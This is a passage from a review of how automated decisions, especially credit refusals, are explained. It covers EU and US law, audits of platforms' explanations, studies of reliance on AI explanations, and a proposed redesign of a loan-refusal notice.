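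The 16-month delay could become much longer for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a provider can keep selling units of the same unchanged system without extra obligations. Read literally, Article 111 also exempts a bank with an old model from Article 86. Lenders rebuild their credit models from time to time, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

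### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for far longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

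Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must describe the factors it actually considered. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender whose model refuses people partly because of their postcode would therefore break the rule if it replaced the postcode with a less objectionable reason.

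However, the rule requires little beyond the names of the factors. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived there for too short a time. The European ruling would entitle CK to more than that.

Lenders can also choose how to identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, but also allows other methods. Since the comparison group can change the leading reason, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, two lenders using the same model could lawfully send the same applicant different reasons.

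The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, has issued guidance on how these rules apply to AI. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender can't excuse a vague or inaccurate notice on the grounds that its model is too complex to explain. A 2023 circular covered the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for lenders to tick. If none of them is the real reason, the lender has to write its own. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped could not simply write "purchasing history". It would probably have to say what kind of shop or purchase had counted against her.

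Such circulars explain how the regulator interprets the law. They do not bind lenders by themselves, and the regulator can withdraw them. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation. A circular mainly affects how confidently a lender can predict enforcement.

| | GDPR, as applied in CK's case | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
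|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision | The organisation that uses the AI system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Fully automated ones with significant effects | Those that rely on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit and similar decisions |
| What the person receives | Which of her data the company used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
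| Can she use it now? | Yes | Probably not before December 2027 | Yes |

### Checking displays from outside

Some of the best evidence on whether companies' explanations are accurate comes from social media. In a 2018 audit, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou and colleagues studied the message Facebook showed to users who asked why they were seeing an advertisement. They recruited volunteers, bought advertisements aimed at them, and used a browser extension to collect the explanations. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria, they could check each explanation against them.

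An audit of Facebook's ad explanations found that they were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. An advertiser might select people by several characteristics, but apart from basics such as age and location, the explanation would show only one, usually the one shared by the most people. An advertiser who targeted a sensitive characteristic could therefore add a second one that nearly everyone shares, and the explanation would show the harmless one instead. Facebook has since changed the feature, so the audit no longer describes what users see, but the same weakness could affect any display that shows one factor out of several.

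*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, a 2024 study by Mousavi and colleagues, examined the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. The researchers ran automated accounts and recorded everything those accounts did, so they knew how each viewer had behaved but not how TikTok had targeted the videos. TikTok's reasons were generic, and some did not match the account's behaviour.

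This kind of test can show that a reason is false about the user, but not that the reason actually led to the recommendation. Even if an account has liked similar videos, the platform may have recommended this one because it was popular nearby.

Neither method is easy to apply to lending. Researchers can buy advertisements and open accounts, but lenders check applicants' identities and credit histories, so nobody can lawfully submit applications from hundreds of invented people and compare the refusal notices. Outsiders could collect real notices from volunteers, but they would not know how the lender had reached its decisions. A proper audit therefore needs the lender's cooperation or an authority that can investigate without it.

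### When the explainer and the reader are opponents

Some researchers doubt that post-hoc explanations can serve people affected by automated decisions at all. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) makes this objection by contrasting two situations. A developer who uses an explanation method to find faults in her own model has no reason to mislead herself. But when a lender explains a refusal to an applicant who might sue, their interests conflict, and the lender controls the explanation.

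The objection rests on Krishna and colleagues' finding that explanation methods can disagree. A lender can try several methods and settings and keep the most convenient explanation. The applicant can't prove that explanation wrong, because it is correct by the method that produced it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unsuitable for providing the transparency the law seeks.

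An authority with full access to the model could check the lender's explanation. But it could also test the model directly, for instance by changing the postcode on a thousand applications and counting how many refusals turn into approvals. The lender's explanation would add little to such a test.

The objection is strong against ranked lists of factors but weaker against statements that make precise claims. "At 30 percent credit use, we would have approved the loan" is either true or false for a given model, regardless of the method used to produce the statement. The lender can still choose the most flattering of several counterfactuals, but it can't make a false one true by changing the method's settings. This is a good reason to prefer the form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested.

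Regulators could also require lenders to use one method and one comparison group. Lenders could then no longer pick whichever ones gave the most convenient reason, and auditors could recalculate each notice to check it. The required method would still be somewhat arbitrary, and it would handle some cases badly, such as when factors matter only in combination. US law instead leaves the method open.

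An explanation can also be useful because it commits the lender to a reason. Once a lender has written that it refused someone for late payments, it will struggle to tell a court later that the real reason was her income. An authority that collects thousands of notices can look for people who paid late and got the loan anyway. Such contradictions would not prove bad faith, as Zhou and Joachims found, but they would give an investigator specific cases on which to test the model.

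None of this helps the applicant when she reads the notice. The dark patterns and selective reasons described in the previous section suggest that Bordt and colleagues are right about the conflict of interests. If they are, she should treat the notice as the lender's side of the case, though she can still learn from it what the lender is willing to say publicly.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

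Conflicting interests also affect the lender's employees. An explanation could prompt a loan officer to correct an unfair estimate before any applicant had to complain, but only if she reads it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School tested whether people in that role want to read explanations, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes the results.

Participants played loan officers and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80 percent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when one was available.

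Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender. They were more likely than others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially after hearing that the explanation might involve race and gender. In one version, which drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment.

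To test whether participants disliked extra reading, Chan replaced the details about race and gender with arbitrary ones, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The participants seem instead to have avoided information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. Real loan officers have training, supervisors and legal duties that these participants lacked, so the effect may differ in size among them, though the incentive is common in lending.

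A second experiment had no conflict between fairness and profit, and people still undervalued explanations. The AI system had labelled a loan "high risk", perhaps because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that gap was the cause. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had been studying full-time for a professional certificate during those two years.

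This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the certificate gave participants a reason to disregard the label if the gap had caused it, and changed nothing if something else had. But the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers took them through the logic step by step.

An appeal works by combining the same two pieces of information. The applicant knows about the certificate, and the lender knows that the gap raised her estimated risk. Unless the notice mentions the gap, she has no reason to bring up the certificate. Even if she does, the officer handling her appeal can't tell whether it matters unless he looks at what affected the estimate.

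### Records, access and a route of appeal

An investigator can check only what the lender has kept. To test whether a notice was faithful, the investigator needs the version of the model that made the decision, the figures that went into it, the score and the limit, the method and comparison group used to produce the reasons, and the notice as the applicant received it. If the lender has replaced the model and deleted the old one, nobody can rerun the application, and it becomes almost impossible to prove that a stated reason was false.

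US lenders must keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to judge it, for 25 months after telling the consumer the result. It is unclear whether they must also keep the model. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months and to tell people when such a system was involved in a decision about them. The Omnibus postponed both duties. Until the duty to tell people applies, they may not know that there was an automated decision to ask about.

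The Omnibus does give one body, the European Commission's AI Office, strong powers of access. The office can order companies to open their AI systems to it and explain them, to preserve data and documents, and to let its officials inspect premises and question staff. It can also appoint independent auditors. A company that gives it misleading information risks a fine, and one that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. Unlike someone reading an explanation on a refusal page, the AI Office can check the explanation it receives and punish the company if it is false.

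A lender's credit model, however, will usually fall outside the AI Office's powers. The Office has exclusive powers over AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and over systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. According to Cuatrecasas, these powers exclude systems used by financial institutions that are subject to rules for their own sector. National authorities remain responsible for those systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several member states had still not appointed authorities for certain AI systems when the Omnibus became law. Only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a contact point.

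Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents. Under the amended Article 77, they apply to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. But the article covers only documents that companies create or keep because of the AI Act. Many of the duties to create them do not start until December 2027, so an equality body that applied today might find little to request. Its powers under other laws are unaffected.

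Detecting discrimination is also difficult because an auditor comparing refusal rates by ethnicity needs to know applicants' ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows companies to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but does not oblige them to look for it. It also bars them from sharing data they process on this basis and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules are sensible protections for privacy, but they also mean that the lender may be the only party able to run the most direct test of its model for discrimination, and that the evidence may have been deleted by the time someone complains.

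Finally, the applicant needs a way to challenge the decision. The GDPR gives people the right to have a person review a fully automated decision about them. The US notice does not give her this right, though she can dispute errors in her credit report and sue for discrimination. BEUC proposes that, under the AI Act, she first ask the company for an explanation and then complain to the national authority if the answer suggests a breach. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked and, if they refuse, to give reasons within a short deadline.

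That route would be an improvement, but people who rely on the explanation to decide whether to complain will not do so if it is reassuring. An authority should therefore accept complaints from people whose notices look in order, and examine a sample of decisions that nobody has complained about. The company's reviewer needs the full record and the power to reverse the decision. Given Chan's experiment, tying the reviewer's pay to how many loans are repaid also seems unwise.

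## Designs that make the explanation true to the system and open about its limits

Complaints and inspections catch a bad explanation only after the applicant has read it. A lender can also improve the explanation itself. It can choose a model simple enough to print, state how reliable its explanations are, label them honestly, point out weaknesses, or give no explanation when it has no accurate one. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on users, but others are still suggestions.

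### Models simple enough to print

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which people can read, instead of trying to explain complex ones. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model in every respect, it would be the same model and nobody would need the original. Afroogh and colleagues build a similar argument into their definitions, under which an explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, while an interpretable model provides its own explanation.

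The earlier risk score adds 10 points for each late payment and half a point for each percent of the credit limit in use. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50, it would refuse the applicant with two late payments and 80 percent credit use, who scores 60. The lender can show her the whole calculation. She can then check both figures and work out that she would have passed with one late payment or with 60 percent credit use. If she has the rule, she doesn't need either of the two explanation methods that disagreed about which factor mattered more to her score.

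Real credit models use more factors. Afroogh and colleagues call a model interpretable if developers and experts in the field can understand it directly. A scorecard with 30 factors could meet that definition and still be too long for a letter. Publishing the rule also helps competitors copy it and lets applicants adjust their figures to suit it.

People disagree most about whether simple models are less accurate. Rudin argues that carefully built simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful factors, as credit histories do. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that when many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular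 lender will find one.

Afroogh and colleagues, by contrast, write that today's successful models often owe their performance to opaque internal workings. They mainly discuss large neural networks, so they and Rudin may both be right. In lending, the dispute is partly commercial. Zest AI (2025), which sells machine-learning models to lenders, accuses older companies of pushing the industry towards "so-called 'interpretable' models", and cites its own experiment as proof that its explanations are accurate. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the older companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute.

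A lender can find out whether a simple model is less accurate than a complex one for its own customers by training both on the same records. If the simple model misjudged one more applicant in every 100, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes a year, and some of those would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

Even a readable model does not make people good at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two factors or eight, and only some people could see its formula. Those who saw the two-factor formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow its good estimates more closely. When the model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, people who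 could see its formula were worse at correcting the error. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

This is a bigger problem for the loan officer than for the applicant. The officer has to notice when the rule fits a case poorly, and seeing the formula may distract her from what is unusual about the case. The applicant mainly wants to know what the lender did with her figures, and with a simple model the lender can tell her exactly.

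### Stating how reliable an explanation is

A lender that keeps a complex model could tell each applicant how often its explanations match the model for people like them. In the earlier example, a stand-in model agreed with the lender's model for 95 percent of all applicants but for only 60 percent of the 50 who lived in one postcode. An applicant from that postcode should see the 60 percent figure. Because the group is so small, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The lender could also still choose to put her in a group with a higher figure.

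The fidelity score also depends on the test used to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two removal tests described earlier, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They want evaluators to state and justify the choices that went into a test, but do not say which of the two is better. For an applicant, a plain account of the test may be more useful than a score. "We replaced your late payments and credit use with typical figures, and your estimated risk fell from 40 to 18 percent" is easier to understand than "fidelity: 82 percent".

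Some explanations change when the lender runs the same method again. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME's rankings depend on random noise and on how many altered copies of a record the method samples. A lender could disclose this instability by running LIME 100 times and reporting, for example, that late payments ranked first in 70 runs. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) proposes another way to estimate an explanation's uncertainty, based on how complicated the boundary between the model's possible decisions is near the case being explained.

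Lenders could also compare the results of different explanation tools. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) tested credit-explanation tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, and several free ones on the same lending models. It evaluated the tools' fidelity and whether they gave consistent answers to the same questions. A lender that compared tools for each refusal could warn the applicant when the results differed.

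Such warnings might not help readers. *Why not both?* (2023) suggests telling people how robust an explanation is and predicts that this will make them more sceptical, but does not test the idea. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested something similar by showing people one explanation that supported a model's prediction and another that disagreed with it. People who saw both accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a single explanation. But they also agreed with the model less often overall, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The second explanation may therefore have made them more cautious without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

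There is better evidence from software that answers questions about pictures. Blind people can use such software, but cannot check its answers against the picture. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, gave each explanation two scores. "Visual fidelity" is the share of its claims about the picture that another model confirms. "Contrastiveness" measures how well it rules out the other possible answers:

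contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all the answers.

In one example, the software looked at a photograph of a building with a clock and wrongly answered that it was noon. In its explanation, it mentioned the clock but not the time on it, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its highest. The explanation's visual fidelity was 0.50. A language model rated its support for noon at 0.98, for afternoon (the right answer) at 0.72, and for morning at 0.01. Its contrastiveness was therefore 0.98 divided by the total of 1.71, or about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which would give a reader reason to be careful.

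The researchers then asked people to judge answers without seeing the pictures, with 30 people in each group. On one set of questions, adding the combined score to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. People believed incorrect answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct ones 5.3 points less often. Since both kinds of mistake fell, the score seems to have improved people's judgement and not only made them more cautious. It also worked better than a random number, so its content mattered. However, the analysis left out every "unsure" response, so part of the gain could come from people declining to judge the hardest cases.

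Another result is less encouraging for fidelity notices. When He and colleagues kept the numbers but changed their labels on the screen, people responded almost the same way. They seem to have treated any number as a sign of whether the answer was right. That did little harm in this experiment, because the scores were designed to indicate that. But a loan notice would report how well the explanation matched the lender's model, and the model can be wrong even when the explanation matches it perfectly. An applicant who reads "95 percent accurate" beside her reasons might conclude that the refusal is 95 percent certain to be right.

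Research on showing users the AI's confidence in the answer itself gives no clear guidance either. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports mixed results from earlier studies. In one, people relied on the AI about as much when its confidence was below 30 percent as when it was above 70 percent.

### Labels and warnings

A chatbot's provider usually has no fidelity figure to report, but it can at least label the text. The screen might show this note above a reply to "why?": "The model wrote this justification after giving its answer. It is not a record of how it reached the answer." The label would meet Sarkar's objection to presenting justifications as explanations, and adding it would take almost no work.

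It is less certain that the label would change what people do. The closest evidence is about hedged wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A label on every reply could easily have the same effect, because it doesn't help readers tell good replies from bad ones. To make readers more accurate, it would have to get them to check the replies. Hedging may have done this in Park and colleagues' experiment, where people reported more errors in hedged explanations than in confident ones.

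More specific warnings might do better. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a paper from the March 2026 MIRAGE workshop on misleading AI explanations, proposes labels that state what an explanation should and should not be used for. For example, a description of a system's training data could carry a note that it helps readers judge what the data cover, but not whether a particular prediction is correct or fair. Anik and Bunt did not test these labels on users.

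A second explanation could correct likely misreadings of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes this because even clear explanations can lead people to generalise too far. For instance, the loan officer who has seen late payments listed in ten refusals could also see how many applicants the model approved despite late payments. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a conversation to guide people away from conclusions that an explanation does not support.

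A provider could test some generated reasons before choosing how to label them. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a simple test. When a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, the tester supplies the fact and asks again. In one example, the question was which of two named films had the director who died later. The model had six films to choose from, and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. That film was not one of the two in the question, so a date of death should not have made it the right choice. The stated reason sounds sensible but probably does not explain the rejection. A provider that ran many such tests could report how often supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice, which would be more informative than a standard disclaimer.

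### Revealing weaknesses on purpose

"Seamful" design deliberately shows some of the joins between the parts of a system, which software designers usually try to hide. Ehsan and Riedl borrow the idea from research on computers built into everyday surroundings and apply it to AI explanations. A seamful explanation reveals imperfections that help users understand the system and leaves out details that would only distract them. They hope this will make users stop and think instead of accepting the explanation at once. For example, they suggest prompting users with what-if questions.

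A loan page might usefully disclose facts about the system's limits that even an accurate list of factors would leave out. One might be the date of the lender's data. If the credit-use figure is a month old, the applicant may already have paid off the debt that led to the refusal. Another might be that the model learned from few self-employed borrowers, which would give a self-employed applicant a reason to ask for a review.

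Ehsan and Riedl do not test seamful explanations on users. A later paper by Ehsan and other colleagues, *Seamful XAI*, tried out the design process with 43 AI practitioners and users and found that it helped them foresee harms and trace their causes. This finding supports using the process to plan a display, but it does not show that people who see the finished display make better decisions.

Admitting weaknesses also carries risks. A lender could admit a trivial flaw to look honest while hiding a serious one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of refused requests, notes that giving every reason for denying someone access to a computer system could also help an attacker probe its defences. For people refused public benefits, it argues that disclosing every reason is better on balance, because someone who learns only one of three reasons may fix that problem, reapply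 and be refused again. A loan applicant's position is closer to that of a benefits applicant, although lenders also have to guard against fraud.

### Giving no explanation

A provider that cannot produce a faithful explanation could decline to give one. He et al. suggest as future work that systems should learn when to show or suppress an explanation, but they did not test this.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested selective display, but it chose when to show explanations based on how much people trusted the AI, not on whether the explanations were faithful. It gave people arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent among people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The result shows that explaining every answer is not always best. But a provider could also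 use supporting arguments to keep doubtful customers agreeing with the AI's mistakes.

Showing explanations only when they are faithful enough could be unfair. Suppose the lender in the earlier example showed its stand-in's reasons only to groups for which fidelity exceeded 90 percent. The 50 applicants from the postcode, whom the model refused far more often, would get no reasons, while the other 950 would. A lender might also prefer to give no reasons, since applicants would then have nothing specific to dispute.

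The law usually requires lenders to explain their decisions, so a lender that can't faithfully explain a model's decision should not let that model decide the case. It could use a simpler model, or have a loan officer decide and record her reasons. Using a loan officer takes staff time, and her reasons may not be faithful either, but she can answer questions about them. A chatbot has more freedom, and can say that it can't reliably explain why it gave its answer, then offer evidence for the answer instead.

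### Rewriting the refused-loan screen

The lender's original screen gave the applicant three reasons:

> We cannot approve your loan. The main reasons are:
>
> - a recent late payment
> - heavy use of your existing credit
> - several recent applications for credit elsewhere

A better version, with invented figures, might read:

> We have refused your loan. A computer model made this decision on 5 October, and no member of staff has reviewed it. The model estimated a 31 percent chance that you would default, and our limit is 25 percent. It used only these figures: one payment 34 days late, in May; 80 percent of your credit limit in use on 3 September; four applications for credit since April; six years of credit history; an income of £27,500; and a loan of £6,000 over three years. Our figures do not include anything you have paid since 3 September. With everything else the same, we would have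 approved the loan if you had been using 45 percent or less of your credit limit. We would still have refused it if you had not made the late payment, but we would have approved it if you had also made two fewer applications for credit. We checked these statements by running your application again with each change. Making one of these changes does not guarantee a future loan. Last year, we refused 17 of every 100 people who made the change we had described and applied again. We have not ranked the reasons, because another accepted ranking method would give a different main reason in about a third of refusals. If a figure is wrong, or there is something we should know, you can call this number by 5 November. A member of staff who can approve the loan will review your whole application. If you still disagree, you can complain to the ombudsman free of charge.

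The first paragraph replaces "we cannot" with an explanation of what made the decision and what limit it applied. The applicant needs to know that no person was involved before she can ask for one. The limit also shows her that the refusal was based on an estimate, and how far she was from approval.

She can check a specific figure like "80 percent on 3 September" more easily than a phrase like "heavy use of your existing credit". The lender also commits itself in writing by giving a full list of factors. She can't confirm that the list is complete, but if an investigator later finds that the model used her postcode, the lender will have made a false written statement. The warning about recent payments is the only limit the screen deliberately points out, and it is included because she may be able to correct the 80 percent figure at once.

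The third paragraph states what would have changed the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that standard attribution methods can highlight factors that are uninformative or misleading for someone seeking approval. In the lending data it studied, some refused applicants could win approval by changing one factor, others had to change several, and some could not win approval whatever they changed. A lender should tell people in the last group that no change would have been enough, so that they don't waste money trying. For everyone else, the lender should list combinations of changes as well as single ones, since correcting a late payment may help only alongside other changes.

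These statements compare the applicant with someone who would only just have passed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this comparison fits the purpose of US refusal notices because it shows where an application fell short. One bank's published illustration instead used a profile with favourable values on every factor, which might lead an applicant to try to improve far more than she needs to.

The screen gives a range, "45 percent or less", because any figure in it would have been enough. Limited evidence suggests that readers respond to ranges. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI significantly more when it explained itself with ranges than when it gave no explanation, while single values had no significant effect. The difference disappeared when the display hid key features, which is another reason to list all the figures. But more reliance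 is not a benefit in itself, so the stronger argument for a range is that it describes the decision more completely.

The fourth paragraph gives two error rates instead of a single fidelity score. The applicant wants to know whether following the notice will get her a loan, and the record of earlier applicants is more direct evidence of that than the match between two models, though still imperfect, because people who reapply may differ from those who give up. The figure of one third for how often the main reason changes follows Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, and a real lender would have to measure its own. The wording ties both numbers to the explanation, so that they are harder to mistake for the chance that the refusal was right.

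The last paragraph invites new facts as well as corrections, because the applicant may know something that changes what a figure means, for example, that she was studying during a gap in her employment. It also promises a review by someone who can reverse the decision.

All this makes the screen about ten times as long as the original, and the extra detail could mislead people. In a study by Anik and Bunt, 32 people read either short or detailed descriptions of an AI system's training data. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt they understood the systems better. Letting people open the details on demand did not reliably reduce the effort. So if a lender asked applicants whether they liked the new screen, they would probably say yes, whether or not it helped them. The lender would learn more by putting a wrong figure in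 a test version and counting how many people noticed it and asked for a review.

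## Designs that help the reader check the answer

The rewritten screen shows the applicant what the lender did with her figures. But the officer who reviews her appeal has to judge whether the model's estimate is right, and even an accurate account of how the model reached it may not help him. Some designs try to make the answer easier to check, others make people think before they accept it, and others show how likely it is to be wrong.

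### A maze and a diagnosis

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In one example, a maze task from Vasconcelos and colleagues, a person can trace the marked path in seconds, accept the answer if the path reaches the exit, and solve the maze herself if the path runs into a wall.

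An explanation rarely lets a doctor check whether a diagnosis is right. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia and lists a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray as its reasons. The doctor can confirm all three, but other illnesses cause the same signs. If the system instead highlights something outside the lung, she should be suspicious, but the diagnosis could still be right, and she has to work it out from the beginning.

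When checking is easy, even a poor system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person called Avery who sorts images correctly 80 percent of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the explanations let Avery recognise every right answer, Avery can accept those and sort the other images alone:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent.

Fok and Weld tested the idea on 29 tasks from earlier studies, checking whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They judged that in 24 of the tasks, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, people and AI together did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone.

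This pattern is striking but may be less clear-cut than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and that isn't always obvious. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes the thesis hard to refute, because anyone can say that a helpful explanation must have made checking somewhat easier.

They also guess that drawing 90 percent of the path would still help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar test, in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. The researchers had wanted the gaps to make people think, but in these tasks people seem to have gained more from being able to check the whole answer.

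The information a reader needs also depends on the question. In another of Fok and Weld's variations, the maze has three exits and the AI picks one as the nearest. A path to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away, so the reader needs the shortest path to each. Likewise, an applicant who asks a chatbot which of three lenders is cheapest needs the total cost of each loan, not just reasons to choose one.

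### When nobody can check the answer yet

A loan officer cannot verify a prediction of default when deciding on the loan. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the officer should have followed the AI in one case and not in the other, even though the officer could not have told them apart.

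They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than that person would. By that definition, the officer needs to know how the model's record on similar applicants compares with his own, which he can't learn from a list of reasons.

Fok and Weld conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. Even a made-up derivation is adequate if it lets the reader confirm the answer. This seems right for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is correct. But a loan applicant who suspects that the lender used her postcode needs a faithful explanation, because she wants to know what the model did.

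### Passages and contradictions

Answers to factual questions are often easy to check. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a passage from a trusted source saying so, the reader can confirm the answer without leaving the page. Fok and Weld contrast this with highlighted phrases in a film review. A few words of praise may explain why a model labelled the review positive, but the reader can't tell from them whether the rest of the review is negative.

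This may be why sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite. A quoted passage should work better than a bare link because it takes less effort to check, if the system copies the passage exactly and the source is reliable. Quoted passages help less with advice, since the applicant can't confirm from a fee schedule that they should take the loan.

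In the same study, inconsistencies in the explanation had a similar effect. A reader who notices a contradiction can tell that at least one statement is false, even if she knows nothing about the subject. But a provider can remove contradictions without correcting the answer, and many wrong answers contain none. Readers may need to see two versions to notice a problem. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A chatbot could answer the same question several times and show where its answers differ, so that readers can still see inconsistencies.

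### Making people answer first

A design can also try to change the reader's habits. Cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine, interrupts quick judgements and makes people think when they decide. Doctors do this with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Shown pictures of meals, they chose which ingredient to remove from each to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion, depending on which forcing design they were given. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

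| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which was not significant.

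Overall accuracy rose by only one point, and the averages suggest that forcing also led people to reject good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. The smaller rise implies that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. This calculation is rough, and the paper doesn't report the comparison.

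Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. If waiting really works as well as answering first, the benefit may come from the delay rather than from extra thought. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) sets up a direct test of this with two designs. One withholds a language model's help until the user has engaged with the task, and the other withholds it for a similar time regardless of what the user does.

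Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues on advice from language models, in which several interventions made people accept bad advice less often but did not improve appropriate reliance, much as in the meal experiment.

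### Questions about a plan

Newer AI tools often show a plan of the steps they propose to take, before or alongside the finished work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice errors. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the five. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

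The only significant difference in overreliance was between the two kinds of question, with less overreliance after questions about assumptions than after what-if questions (p = .008). Neither kind differed significantly from no questions. According to the abstract, questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the what-if questions may simply have increased it. People nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful.

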